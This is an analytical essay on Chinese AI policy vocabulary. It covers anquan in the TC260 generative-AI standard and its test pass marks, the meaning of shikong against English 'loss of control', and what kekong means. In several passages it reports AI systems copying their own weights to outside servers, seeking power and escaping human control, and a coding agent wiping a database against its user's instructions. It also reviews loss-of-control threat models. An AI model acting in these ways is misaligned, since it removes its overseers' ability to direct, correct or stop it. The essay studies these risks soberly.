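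At least three of the 31 risks are political: inciting people to subvert state power, endangering national security or the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining social stability. The same category contains terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, "false and harmful information", and anything else that the law bans. The last two could easily be used for political purposes. Nine risks concern discrimination, two concern privacy and personal information, and two concern reliability. The rest include copyright infringement, unfair competition and damage to someone's reputation. No item specifically covers an AI system that deceives its users or helps to make a weapon, although an answer that did either might fall under one of the broader headings.

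The list takes its structure from the Interim Measures, and its five categories closely follow the five paragraphs of Article 4 on what companies must respect. For example, the article forbids discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health, and the standard has a separate risk for each, plus a ninth for other kinds of discrimination. A European regulator probably wouldn't call this a list of safety risks. TC260 turned legal duties into anquan risks, so for a company's compliance department, an anquan chatbot is largely one that stays within the law.

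### What the tests measure

To test a chatbot's answers, a company draws at least 1,000 questions from its bank and checks how many answers contain none of the 31 risks. It does this once by hand and once with keyword filters or a classification model, which sorts text automatically. At least 90 per cent of the answers must pass each time. The test for training data is stricter. People check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and 96 per cent must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and 98 per cent of that sample must pass.

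The company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. One contains questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer, such as a request for a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the socialist system. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of 300 questions from this bank. The other bank contains questions that the chatbot should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them. Many questions in this second bank are about China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 on each subject.

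A chatbot built to avoid politics altogether would fail the second refusal test, because political anquan in this standard means saying acceptable things about China.

The pass marks also show what kind of harm the drafters had in mind, because an average pass mark makes sense only if single failures are tolerable. If a company wrote 2,000 questions with only the minimum of 50 on subversion, its chatbot could get all 50 wrong and still score above 90 per cent overall, though regulators would hardly approve it. One rude answer in a hundred may be tolerable, but one working recipe for a virus in a hundred answers certainly isn't. Adding bioweapons to the list as a thirty-second risk would therefore do little good without a different kind of test.

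Some of the standard is about security in the engineers' sense. Companies must watch for attacks through user input, inspect their models for backdoors and keep the computers that train a model separate from those that run it. CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" but often switched to "security" in such passages. The heading of the requirement to separate the computers is "Model Environment Security" in the main text and "Model Environment Safety" in the appendix. They also translated the titles of two companion standards differently, using "Safety Specifications" for the one on data annotation and "Security Specifications" for the one on training data. CSET's translation of an earlier draft on training data, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), also had "Safety Specifications" in its title.

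### The clause on deception and weapons

The 31 risks hardly changed between the first draft and the final standard. Most of what did change was in the rules around them.

| Provision | October 2023 draft | February 2024 technical document | May 2024 draft standard | April 2025 final standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caution about deceptive or self-replicating AI, malware, and biological or chemical weapons | No | Yes | No | No |
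| Guiding the model towards "positive" content | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Checks on the supply of chips and software | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regular inspection of models for backdoors | No | No | No | Yes |

In a general section of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), TC260 tells companies to do other anquan work on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Four months later, TC260 added a sentence to that section telling companies to pay close attention to generative AI's long-term risks and to be careful with AI that might be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on AI's possible use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons.

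The Chinese text, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), refers in this sentence to "long-term risks" (长期风险, changqi fengxian) just before the part about deceptive and self-copying AI, and to "anquan risks" after malware and weapons. Read strictly, the sentence applies anquan only to misuse. One sentence is weak evidence that the term is limited in this way, especially in a document about anquan, but it does show that the drafters could write about misbehaving AI without using the word.

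The sentence had little practical force in any case, because it is in chapter 4 and the assessment companies had to carry out covered only chapters 5 to 8. A company could therefore pass every part of the assessment without considering self-copying AI.

By May 2024 the drafters had removed the sentence on extreme risks. The general section of the draft national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), instead names cybersecurity, data security and personal information as the key issues. The deletion is weak evidence that the drafters had lost interest in extreme risks, because they also removed things that few people would expect Chinese censors to give up, such as the instruction to detect problems in what users type and guide the model towards "positive" content.

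More likely, the drafters were turning general advice into requirements that an inspector can check. An appendix to the final standard gives inspectors a method, an expected result and a judging rule for each set of requirements. "Pay close attention to long-term risks" doesn't fit that format, although the drafters could have replaced it with a checkable requirement, such as a set of questions about pathogens. The standard that companies now follow contains nothing specific about deceptive AI or biological weapons.

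Anquan has another meaning in the checks on chips and software. Between February 2024 and the final standard, the drafts called for companies to assess supply chain anquan, above all whether supplies would be continuous and stable. The danger is that a foreign government might stop a Chinese company from buying chips. English speakers would call this supply chain security, which is distinct from misalignment, misuse and threats to political security.

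### The AI Safety Governance Framework

In September 2024, four months after the sentence on deception and weapons disappeared from the draft standard, TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), which covers both subjects. It describes 26 risks. One is that AI will make it easier for non-experts to design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the last on the list is that AI will become uncontrollable. Others include stolen models, biased training data, leaked trade secrets, export restrictions and "cognitive warfare".

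TC260 also published an official English text, which uses both "safety" and "security" for anquan. In the table of contents, 12 of the 14 entries contain "safety" and none contain "security". But the first principle on the first page is a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", with equal emphasis on "development and security". In the eleven principles that open the document, "security" appears three times and "safety" twice, and the Chinese text uses anquan in all five places.

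The framework's English text doesn't follow the engineers' distinction between "safety" and "security". One section describes how an AI system in a car or a hospital might hallucinate, break down or make a bad decision. An engineer would call this a safety problem, but the text calls it a security threat to users' "personal safety". Elsewhere, one sentence lists threats to the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security and "ideological security" under the heading "information and content safety", which an American parent would probably expect to cover protecting children online.

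TC260's translators, like DigiChina's, mostly seem to have used whatever sounds normal in English. They usually translated AI anquan as "AI safety", a term foreign readers already knew. Sometimes they used both "safety" and "security", but not always consistently. One measure in the main text concerns training "AI safety talents", while the summary table at the end has talent in "AI safety and security".

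TC260 released Framework 2.0 a year later, on 15 September 2025. Companies do not have to comply with it, but Sheehan and Singer, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), take it seriously as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. They note that TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre formally produced the framework, but that leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, also took part. They think it may become a basis for later policy.

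The earlier version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Version 2.0 adds "derivative" risks, which come from the spread of AI through society, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. They include lost jobs, pressure on energy and other resources, and damage to education and innovation. English speakers worry about these things too, but would rarely call an electricity shortage an AI safety risk.

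Framework 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious". The grade depends on where and how widely people use a system, and on how intelligent it is. The criteria don't include whether anyone intends harm, so the grades don't separate safety from security either.

English descriptions of Framework 2.0 in the Chinese press are just as mixed. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, uses both "safety risks" and "security risks", and lists national security, social stability and the survival of humanity among the framework's aims. In another China Daily report, an official from the emergency response centre says that the framework promotes "safe, trustworthy and controllable" AI development. Anquan probably covers all three of the aims Jiang describes.

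### The company commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed voluntary 人工智能安全承诺 (rengong zhineng anquan chengnuo), "AI anquan commitments". They promised, among other things, to set up anquan teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on the anquan of the most advanced AI. The commitments were translated into English as "AI Safety Commitments". They were much like the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul that May.

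The China Media Project, which studies the language of Chinese politics and media, argues that foreigners saw an agreement on safety that wasn't there. The generative AI standard strongly supports this argument. A Chinese company could test its model's anquan with the question bank, find that 90 per cent of the answers were free of the 31 risks, and honestly say that it had kept a promise of safety testing. An English reader who learns that DeepSeek has made such a promise may instead imagine researchers checking whether a model can deceive people or design a virus. The four companies named above knew this meaning of anquan well, since they or their subsidiaries helped draft the final standard.

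The same drafting lists also contain evidence against the China Media Project's interpretation. Subsidiaries or affiliates of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft the February 2024 document, which mentions deceptive AI and biological weapons. When the three companies signed the commitments ten months later, they must have known that anquan work could include such dangers. The promise of research on advanced AI would also be odd if anquan meant only the content of answers. The English title proved very little about what the companies had agreed to, but the claim that they had only censorship in mind goes too far.

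Writing about Framework 2.0, Sheehan and Singer see growing concern in China about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. They say this concern exists alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. The two versions of the framework support their finding. The risk of uncontrollable AI was the last of 26 items in 2024, and a year later the subject was prominent enough for Sheehan and Singer to put it in their subtitle.

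The national standard, by contrast, had lost its only sentence on deceptive AI by May 2024, and the final version of April 2025 did not restore it. Concern about extreme risks has therefore grown in Framework 2.0, which experts wrote as guidance, while the tests companies must pass still mostly concern content. This difference doesn't make the experts' concern insincere, and timing may explain part of it, because the standard came out five months before Framework 2.0.

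SESEC expects new national and industry standards to follow from the five risk levels, and TC260 is already working on one for classifying and grading AI applications. If a later standard requires companies to test whether a model deceives its users or helps with weapons, and sets a pass mark, a Chinese company's promise of anquan testing will be much closer to what foreigners thought it meant in 2024.

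## Shikong and "loss of control"

Chinese writers usually call the danger of AI escaping human control shikong (失控), which translators usually render literally as "loss of control". But in English AI policy, "loss of control" has become a technical term for one kind of disaster, while shikong is still an everyday word. Framework 2.0, for example, also uses shikong for the risk that terrorists will learn from AI how to make weapons.

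### Shikong in official Chinese

Chinese officials use shikong about many things unrelated to machines. In March 2021 the Chinese government's State Council Information Office published its annual criticism of human rights in the United States. The heading of the chapter on COVID-19 began 疫情严重失控 (yiqing yanzhong shikong), "epidemic seriously out of control". The official English heading has "Incompetent Pandemic Containment" instead. That November, Xi told Joe Biden in a video meeting that they should keep relations between their countries from 脱轨失控 (tuogui shikong), "running off the rails and out of control". In February 2023 the Foreign Ministry's position paper on Ukraine asked all sides to prevent the crisis from getting worse or even shikong, which the ministry translated as "spiraling out of control".

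Officials also use shikong to describe prices that keep rising despite government efforts to hold them down. Public opinion can be shikong too, for instance when angry posts spread faster than censors can delete them.

In all these cases, somebody had the job of managing the situation and has failed, or may fail. The 2021 English heading explicitly puts the blame on the people in charge of containment. Something can be shikong without having aims of its own, as in the case of the virus. The failure needn't be permanent either. Xi did not mean, when he spoke to Biden, that relations between their countries could never recover once out of control.

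### "Loss of control" in English AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of the report that Yoshua Bengio leads, defines loss of control much more narrowly. The term covers general-purpose AI that is "outside of anyone's control" and that people could bring back under control only at extreme cost, if at all. General-purpose systems, such as chatbots and agents, can do many kinds of task.

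The definition excludes a system that obeys a criminal, because the criminal controls it and so it is not outside "anyone's" control. It also excludes a system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off, because regaining control was easy. The report treats such misbehaviour separately, as a reliability problem. The report also sets aside what it calls passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer really make them.

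According to the report, loss of control requires an AI system to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computers. The tendency would most likely come from misalignment, but a person could also build or instruct a system to escape control, perhaps out of malice or a belief that AI should be free. Then the harm would begin as misuse and become loss of control when the system stopped obeying even that person.

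The 2025 edition defined loss of control slightly differently, as a situation with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, a research organisation, pointed out that this left unclear whether people had lost control if they could regain it only with great difficulty and at great cost. Under the 2026 wording, such cases count as loss of control.

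*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which deals with emergency planning, adopts the new definition on the grounds that it covers only catastrophic and existential risks. The definition is broader than that. A program that copied itself across millions of idle computers and did nothing else might be extremely costly to remove, but few people would call it a catastrophe. The report concentrates on very severe cases but also says that the scenarios vary in severity.

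Other English definitions are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI law, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes this definition and the code's next sentence, which lists possible sources of the risk, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking. The definition's breadth depends largely on the word "reliably". Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's whole database after its user had told it to change nothing. The case arguably meets the EU definition because the user couldn't reliably direct the system, but it doesn't meet the Safety Report's because nobody had trouble regaining control.

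A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control even more broadly. The first item on its list of what counts is an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, which, read literally, includes many ordinary software faults.

Stix and colleagues suggest treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, but only 12 were specific enough to estimate the economic damage. They call the mildest cases "deviation". These are fairly easy to contain and cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from an American government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Deviation is close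 to what a Chinese speaker means by calling a machine shikong, although Stix and colleagues worry that using "loss of control" for minor incidents will stop people taking the term seriously.

Even in English, the narrow meaning is specific to AI. Stix and colleagues found that in other fields "loss of control" can refer to a skidding car, an aircraft that leaves its flight path, a stolen file or a missing radioactive source. None of these uses implies that the thing has intentions. In ordinary use, the English term is therefore about as broad as the Chinese one. A Chinese translator who looks up "loss of control" will find shikong, which is right for almost every text except those on advanced AI.

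### Li Qiang's definition

Li Qiang, who teaches military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, tried to define shikong for AI in December 2025. His entry appears in Chinese and English in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

Li begins by saying that Chinese literature has no definition of shikong in the context of AI. The English version says only that there is no "established" definition. The English is more accurate, because Li quotes a 2025 Chinese white paper on AI agents that describes "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控, xingwei shikong), in which an agent leaves its intended course, for example because its developers gave it a badly matched goal, with unpredictable physical consequences.

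Because shikong has no agreed definition, Li starts from its ordinary meaning in Chinese. Control means keeping something within bounds, and shikong is any situation that falls short of control. He sees two sides to it: the thing itself may stop following rules or human wishes, or people may lose their ability to manage it. In the Chinese text, the thing can be a person or a machine, but the English has only "a system", so English readers don't learn that Li's starting definition also covers people.

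He therefore defines an AI system as shikong if it doesn't work towards the goals humans intended, or if humans can't effectively supervise it and intervene.

The second part is fairly close to the Safety Report's definition, but it doesn't require that regaining control be very costly, so a system that nobody can supervise for ten minutes would seem to qualify. The first part is much wider. If a chatbot invents a court ruling and a lawyer cites it, this is shikong because the chatbot hasn't done what its developers intended, even though the lawyer could have stopped using it at any time.

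Li's first part resembles the opening of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so broad and narrow definitions do not divide neatly by language. The scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, chose a narrow definition. Their statement, as Stix and colleagues quote it, refers to AI systems outside anyone's control that pose "catastrophic and existential risks". Chinese specialists who work with foreigners on AI evidently know the narrow meaning, but a Chinese official who writes shikong in a domestic document may not intend it.

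### Two tests from international law

Li also suggests borrowing two legal tests of control that international courts use to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group outside its own forces. The International Court of Justice set out the stricter test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the Contras, rebels whom the US had armed and paid. The court required proof that the US had "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels broke the law. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", in its judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. A state meets this test if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan a group's military actions, as well as financing, training or equipping the group.

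Li proposes replacing the armed group with an AI system. The wording of the looser test fits surprisingly well, since developers do finance, train and equip their models. A company that also planned what its agent was to do would have overall control of the agent. It would have effective control of one particular action if it had directly ordered that action. (Li's version of effective control is a little stricter than the court's, which doesn't always require an order if the state controlled the operation in some other way.)

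The analogy works badly as a definition of shikong. Suppose a travel agency's AI agent books a hotel for a customer without asking anyone. Nobody at the agency ordered that booking, so the agency had no effective control over it in Li's sense. If any lack of such control is shikong, the agent was out of control while doing its job. Overall control has the opposite problem, because a company may meet that test by having paid for an agent, trained it and planned its work, and still be unable to stop it. Li's summary of the test lists what a state contributes to a group's actions, but not whether the state could stop the group.

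The tests also have a different purpose, which is to determine who is responsible for harm that has already happened. A state that had too little control generally isn't responsible for the group's acts. If the same rule applied to AI, a company could defend itself by proving that it had lost control of its system, and carelessness would strengthen that defence.

The analogy is more useful for separating two meanings of control. One officer may set an AI system's general task for the week, while another may approve every strike. Both could say that a human was in control, but a lawyer can use Li's two tests to describe the difference.

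### Framework 2.0 on losing control

Li supports his definition with passages from Framework 2.0, in Chinese and English. The table shows the ones that mention shikong or escape from human control. The English seems to be TC260's own, since its wording on weapons matches Sheehan and Singer's quotations from the framework.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | English version | What the passage is about |
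|---|---|---|---|
| 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 | Shikong of weapons knowledge and capabilities | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons | Terrorists who learn from AI |
| 脱离人类控制 | Slipping from human control | "Loss of human control" | AI that seeks power |
| 失控风险 | Shikong risks | "Uncontrolled risks" | Threats to human survival |
| 人工智能失控风险 | AI shikong risks | "Loss-of-control AI risks" | Misuse and loss of control |
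| 人工智能失控事件 | AI shikong incidents | "Incidents where AI loses control" | Unspecified incidents |

According to the first passage, AI models learn basic facts about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from their training data. Extremists could use a model, together with a tool that looks up further documents, to design or make such weapons. The AI system in this passage does what its users ask, so Sheehan and Singer classify the danger as misuse and discuss loss of human control over AI separately.

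Shikong is still a natural word for it in Chinese, because weapons knowledge has escaped control. Governments try to keep that knowledge from terrorists, and the passage ends with a warning that existing controls would fail. An American official who works on nuclear technology exports would also find "loss of control" normal here. An American who works on AI safety would probably expect the passage to be about an AI system that people can't control, and would not realize otherwise until the mention of terrorists.

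Li's definition comes directly after this passage but doesn't fit it well. A model that helps a terrorist is pursuing the goal a human gave it, and the terrorist can supervise it. It would count as shikong only if "human-intended" meant intended by the developer or by humanity as a whole, and Li doesn't say so.

The passage closest to the English term doesn't contain shikong. It describes how AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The Chinese heading uses 脱离人类控制 (tuoli renlei kongzhi), "slip from human control". Tuoli (脱离) means to break away from something, so the phrase describes something the AI does. In the English heading, "loss of human control", humans lose something, and a reader can't tell whether AI broke away or people merely stopped paying attention. Jiang's wording in China Daily, where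 AI systems seek "to break free of human control", is closer to the Chinese. The Chinese heading also puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks, which the English omits. They suggest that the drafters had some reservations about the word.

A keyword search could easily mislead a researcher who wants to know what Framework 2.0 says about AI escaping human control. Searching the Chinese text for shikong finds the passage about terrorists but misses the heading about AI that competes with humans. Searching the English text for "loss of control" also misses that heading, because it has "human" in the middle of the phrase, and again finds only the passage about terrorists.

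Elsewhere the translators had to interpret 失控风险 (shikong fengxian), which puts "shikong" directly before "risk". Chinese grammar doesn't show whether this means a risk that something will get out of control or a risk that is itself out of control. The translators chose the second reading and wrote "uncontrolled risks that could threaten the survival and development of humanity". The first is much more likely, because the Chinese sentence goes on to say that AI must always remain under human control. "Uncontrolled risks" could include a pandemic or an asteroid. Jiang reports the same idea, from a commentary by the cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing, as "runaway risks", which is shorter and clearer.

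"Incidents where AI loses control" has a different problem. The Chinese means that people can no longer control the AI, but the English sounds as if the AI has lost its temper, or has lost control of something else, as a driver loses control of a car.

"Loss-of-control AI risks" is an accurate translation, but what the heading covers would surprise an English reader. Under it, the framework calls for tighter controls on the end use of AI in fields such as nuclear and biological weapons, so that people can't misuse AI systems. It also calls for developers to test regularly whether a model might get out of control. Preventing misuse therefore comes under shikong even when the term explicitly describes AI, and not only when it describes knowledge, as in the weapons passage in the table.

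Li's list of measures against shikong is broad too. It includes filters that check what users type and what a model answers, and block leaks, attacks and unwanted content. The stated aim is controllable, lawful and anquan output. A Chinese company might reasonably see its political keyword filter as a small defence against shikong, a view that an American reader of the Safety Report would find very odd.

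The drafters still distinguish weapons misuse from AI that escapes control, and Sheehan and Singer describe different remedies for the two. Against weapons misuse, the framework proposes keeping sensitive material out of the training data. For AI that escapes control, it proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also proposes that humans make the final decision at critical stages. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also lists ways for developers to return to an earlier version of a model. The drafters evidently knew that shutting down a model would do little to stop a terrorist who had already copied weapons instructions from it. Hong makes the same distinction in a commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, naming weapons of mass destruction and AI with uncontrollable behaviour as two examples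 of extreme risk.

Shikong can have a political meaning even when it clearly refers to AI that escapes human direction. Sheehan and Singer see in the framework a fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's. For most purposes the two fears lead to the same precautions, because the Party can't stop a machine that nobody can stop.

### Five cases

The table applies shikong in its ordinary Chinese sense and "loss of control" as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it.

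| Case | Is it shikong? | Is it "loss of control"? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent copies itself to outside computers against its developers' wishes | Yes, the agent is | Only if stopping it is extremely costly or impossible |
| A gang uses a leaked AI model to make a bioweapon | Yes, the model and the weapons knowledge are | No, the gang controls the model |
| A false rumour spreads online | Yes, if officials can't contain it | No |
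| Trading software causes a market crash | Yes, the software and the market are | No, if people can stop the software |
| A drone loses its radio link | Yes, the drone is | Usually not |

Chinese and English speakers are most likely to agree about the self-copying agent. A Chinese engineer could call it shikong as soon as it made its first copy, but the Safety Report treats copying as an ability that could lead to loss of control, and more would have to go wrong before the term applied. In one laboratory study that the report cites, a model copied files to new servers after researchers told it the files were its own code and weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it. The researchers could presumably delete the copies, so they hadn't lost control in the report's sense. If a copy spread to computers in forty countries and kept moving, they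 might well have.

A mistranslation would matter most for the leaked model. The developer can't take the model back, so it is shikong from the developer's point of view, and in everyday English the developer has lost control of it too. But the model still obeys the gang. The outcome alone doesn't determine whether a case is loss of control or misuse. Two of the 12 scenarios whose costs Stix and colleagues could estimate are engineered pandemics, which they count as loss of control because of the AI system's part in causing them. If the gang gives the orders, English-speaking specialists will call the same pandemic misuse.

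The viral rumour could spread without AI. If somebody uses AI to write it and a thousand fake accounts to spread it, the case is called misuse in English, while a Chinese official can still call public opinion shikong. If a chatbot invents the rumour unprompted, the chatbot is also shikong under the first part of Li's definition, because it has departed from its intended purpose. This still isn't loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, because the developer can correct the chatbot or take it offline.

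Some market crashes can be reversed quickly. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by several per cent within minutes, and an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped them recover. Most trading software is also too specialised to count as general-purpose AI. But if general-purpose agents caused a crash and did more than $1.4 billion of damage before anyone could stop them, Stix and colleagues might call it "bounded loss of control". A Chinese negotiator and an American one could then use "shikong" and "loss of control" for the same crash.

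Stix and colleagues note that aviation specialists already use "loss of control" in English when a remote pilot can't command a drone. In AI policy the term would apply only if a general-purpose AI system were flying the drone and people couldn't regain control without extreme cost. A drone can also meet the second half of Li's definition without meeting the first. Many drones fly home or land by themselves when the link fails, as their designers intended, so the first half doesn't apply. But no human can intervene during that flight, so under the second half the drone is shikong until it lands.

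## "Controllable" and "under human control"

Chinese officials don't use kekong, "controllable", as the exact opposite of shikong, although the words look like opposites. A data centre full of American chips may work exactly as its Chinese owner intends, so nobody would call it shikong. An official could still complain that it isn't kekong, because Washington can stop the owner from buying replacements. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes that "control" in this word may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An English reader who sees "controllable AI" will probably think it means that people can stop the machine.

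### Three meanings of kekong

The last of these meanings does exist in Chinese. In September 2021, a committee of experts under China's science ministry issued ethical norms for AI, available in English as CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*. One of their six basic requirements is "controllability and trustworthiness". Under that heading, the committee wrote that people should be free to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. The requirement doesn't mention foreign suppliers or political content.

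Zizhu kekong ("indigenous and controllable") concerns suppliers. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to build a zizhu kekong system of AI hardware and software. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* sums this up as a need for better domestic chips and software. Xi had expressed the same idea without the term on 31 October 2018, when he told the Politburo that core AI technologies must be "firmly grasped in our own hands", as DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) translates it. The concern about suppliers is still topical, as Washington announced new limits on China's access to advanced AI chips shortly before Xi met Trump in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi calls for free and open trade at APEC summit*.

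Officials can mean independence from foreigners even when they leave out zizhu. In September 2014 China's banking regulator told banks that about 75 per cent of their information technology should be 安全可控 (anquan kekong) by 2019. American companies read the term in English as "secure and controllable" and feared that it meant "not American". The regulator suspended its detailed rules in 2015 after Washington objected. Four years later Xi asked officials to give equal weight to anquan kekong and open innovation, according to a 2019 collection of his statements by Sichuan University's propaganda department. His call to balance the two suggests that anquan kekong was partly about keeping foreign technology out.

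Kekong can also mean that the authorities can govern what a technology is used for and what it produces. China's rules on "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for deepfakes and other AI-generated content, came into force in January 2023. One sentence in Article 7 requires companies to register users, review their algorithms, check what they publish and have anquan kekong technical safeguards. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy presents the rules as a response to the Party's fear of losing its hold on information. Article 7 is weaker evidence than the passages on stopping AI and on domestic chips, because kekong describes the safeguards, not the AI. An engineer could take it to mean only that the safeguards work, so readers have to infer the political meaning from the other requirements in that sentence.

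### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

Foreign readers most often meet kekong as the last word of the formula 安全、可靠、可控 (anquan, kekao, kekong), "safe, reliable and controllable". China's cabinet called for the "safe, reliable and controllable" development of AI in its national plan of July 2017. Xi used the formula about AI at the Politburo session of October 2018, at the end of a sentence about preventing risks and protecting the people's interests and national security.

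Xi repeated it in April 2025 and again on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The government published the 2026 speech in Chinese as Xi (2026), *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*, and in English as Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. The table compares the wording over eight years.

| Date | Occasion | Chinese | English |
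|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Xi to the Politburo | 安全、可靠、可控 | "secure, reliable, and controllable" (DigiChina) |
| October 2023 | China's Global AI Governance Initiative | The same three, as nouns, plus fairness | "security, reliability, controllability, and fairness" (SESEC) |
| July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" (official) |

A lift, for example, is anquan if nobody gets hurt, kekao (reliable) if it comes whenever someone presses the button, and kekong (controllable) if a person can stop it. It can have some of these properties without the others. A lift with a broken emergency switch may run for years without breaking down, which makes it reliable but not fully controllable. A lift whose doors can crush a hand may be reliable and controllable, but it is not anquan.

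Xi doesn't define the adjectives in either speech, and anquan is broad enough to cover much of what the other two mean. Part of the formula's appeal may be that three two-character words sound good together. But kekong is the only one of the three that implies somebody is in charge.

The official English of 2026 no longer includes "reliable". The translators may have used both "safe" and "secure" for anquan and dropped kekao, or they may have translated kekao as "secure", the reverse of what the UN's translators did in translating "safe, secure and trustworthy" into Chinese. Either way, an English reader doesn't learn that Xi wants AI to work dependably.

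The same sentence also begins differently in the two languages. In Chinese, Xi says that China gives equal weight to development and anquan. In the official English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". Someone who read only the English would think Xi was more cautious than he sounded when he spoke in Shanghai.

### Who is the controller?

In the same speech, Xi called for AI to be "always under human control". Unlike kekong, this phrase mentions a controller, but "human" could refer to at least four different ones.

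The Chinese word for "human" here, renlei (人类), normally means humankind, which suggests that Xi is thinking of the whole species. Some Chinese commentators write about control this way. The scientist Zeng Yi told China Daily in February 2026 that humans would probably fail to understand much of what a superintelligence thought and did, which would make it "less controllable". In People's Daily (2026), Zhu Konglin said that AI must always serve people and never dominate them. Asia News Network's *AI for good*, a commentary on China's 2023 initiative, refers to humanity's ability to "press the stop button at critical moments", but somebody in particular would have to press it, because humankind as a whole can't operate a machine.

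In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 2023 initiative makes "R&D entities" responsible for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", and for building AI that others can review, monitor and trace. A company that can no longer monitor its own model would have failed in this duty, regardless of what its users could do.

The 2021 ethical norms also use renlei for the people who may refuse an AI service or leave an interaction. Those are choices individuals make, so the word must mean individual users here. Xi's use of renlei in his speech is therefore weak evidence that he meant humankind as a whole.

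The controller in Xi's sentence is most likely the state. Before mentioning human control, he lists laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which are mostly things that governments provide. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, reports for DigiChina that participants elsewhere at the conference similarly discussed whether humanoid robots should carry ID cards from the factory to the end of their lives, so that somebody could monitor them. Xi didn't say that the Party alone should be in control, and an international audience would not have welcomed it if he had. Still, the speech offers little support for the idea that "human control" would give individuals more power over AI.

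Arcesati finds a different idea in an essay that the Party's main theory journal published the day before the speech. She thinks the Party may be moving towards a wider definition of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power. That would seem to include the passive loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets aside, and it is hard to see how any inspector could test for it.

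It matters most who controls an AI when the people who could control it disagree. Suppose a student in Wuhan tells an AI agent to post a petition, and the agent refuses because its developer, on a regulator's orders, has blocked petitions. The developer and the state control the AI, but the student doesn't. If the agent posts the petition anyway, the student gains control and the other two lose it. Humans are in control in both cases, so the phrase "under human control" doesn't help anyone choose between them. The Taiwanese site UDN opened its report *習近平出席WAIC* (2026) by saying that Xi wanted AI to be 始終可控, "always controllable", without naming a controller. The omission loses relatively little of his meaning, because adding "human" wouldn't specify which people should have control.

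### An engineer's answer

People who build or study AI agents can't leave the matter so open, because they have to decide who may do what. *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (Wu Hequan, 2026), an interview first published in the newspaper China Economic Times, shows how one engineer understands control. Wu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, worries that agents may exceed their authority and act without anyone's approval. If something then goes wrong, the cause could be the model's training, the tools it used, its memory or an unclear instruction from the user, so it may be very difficult to say who is liable.

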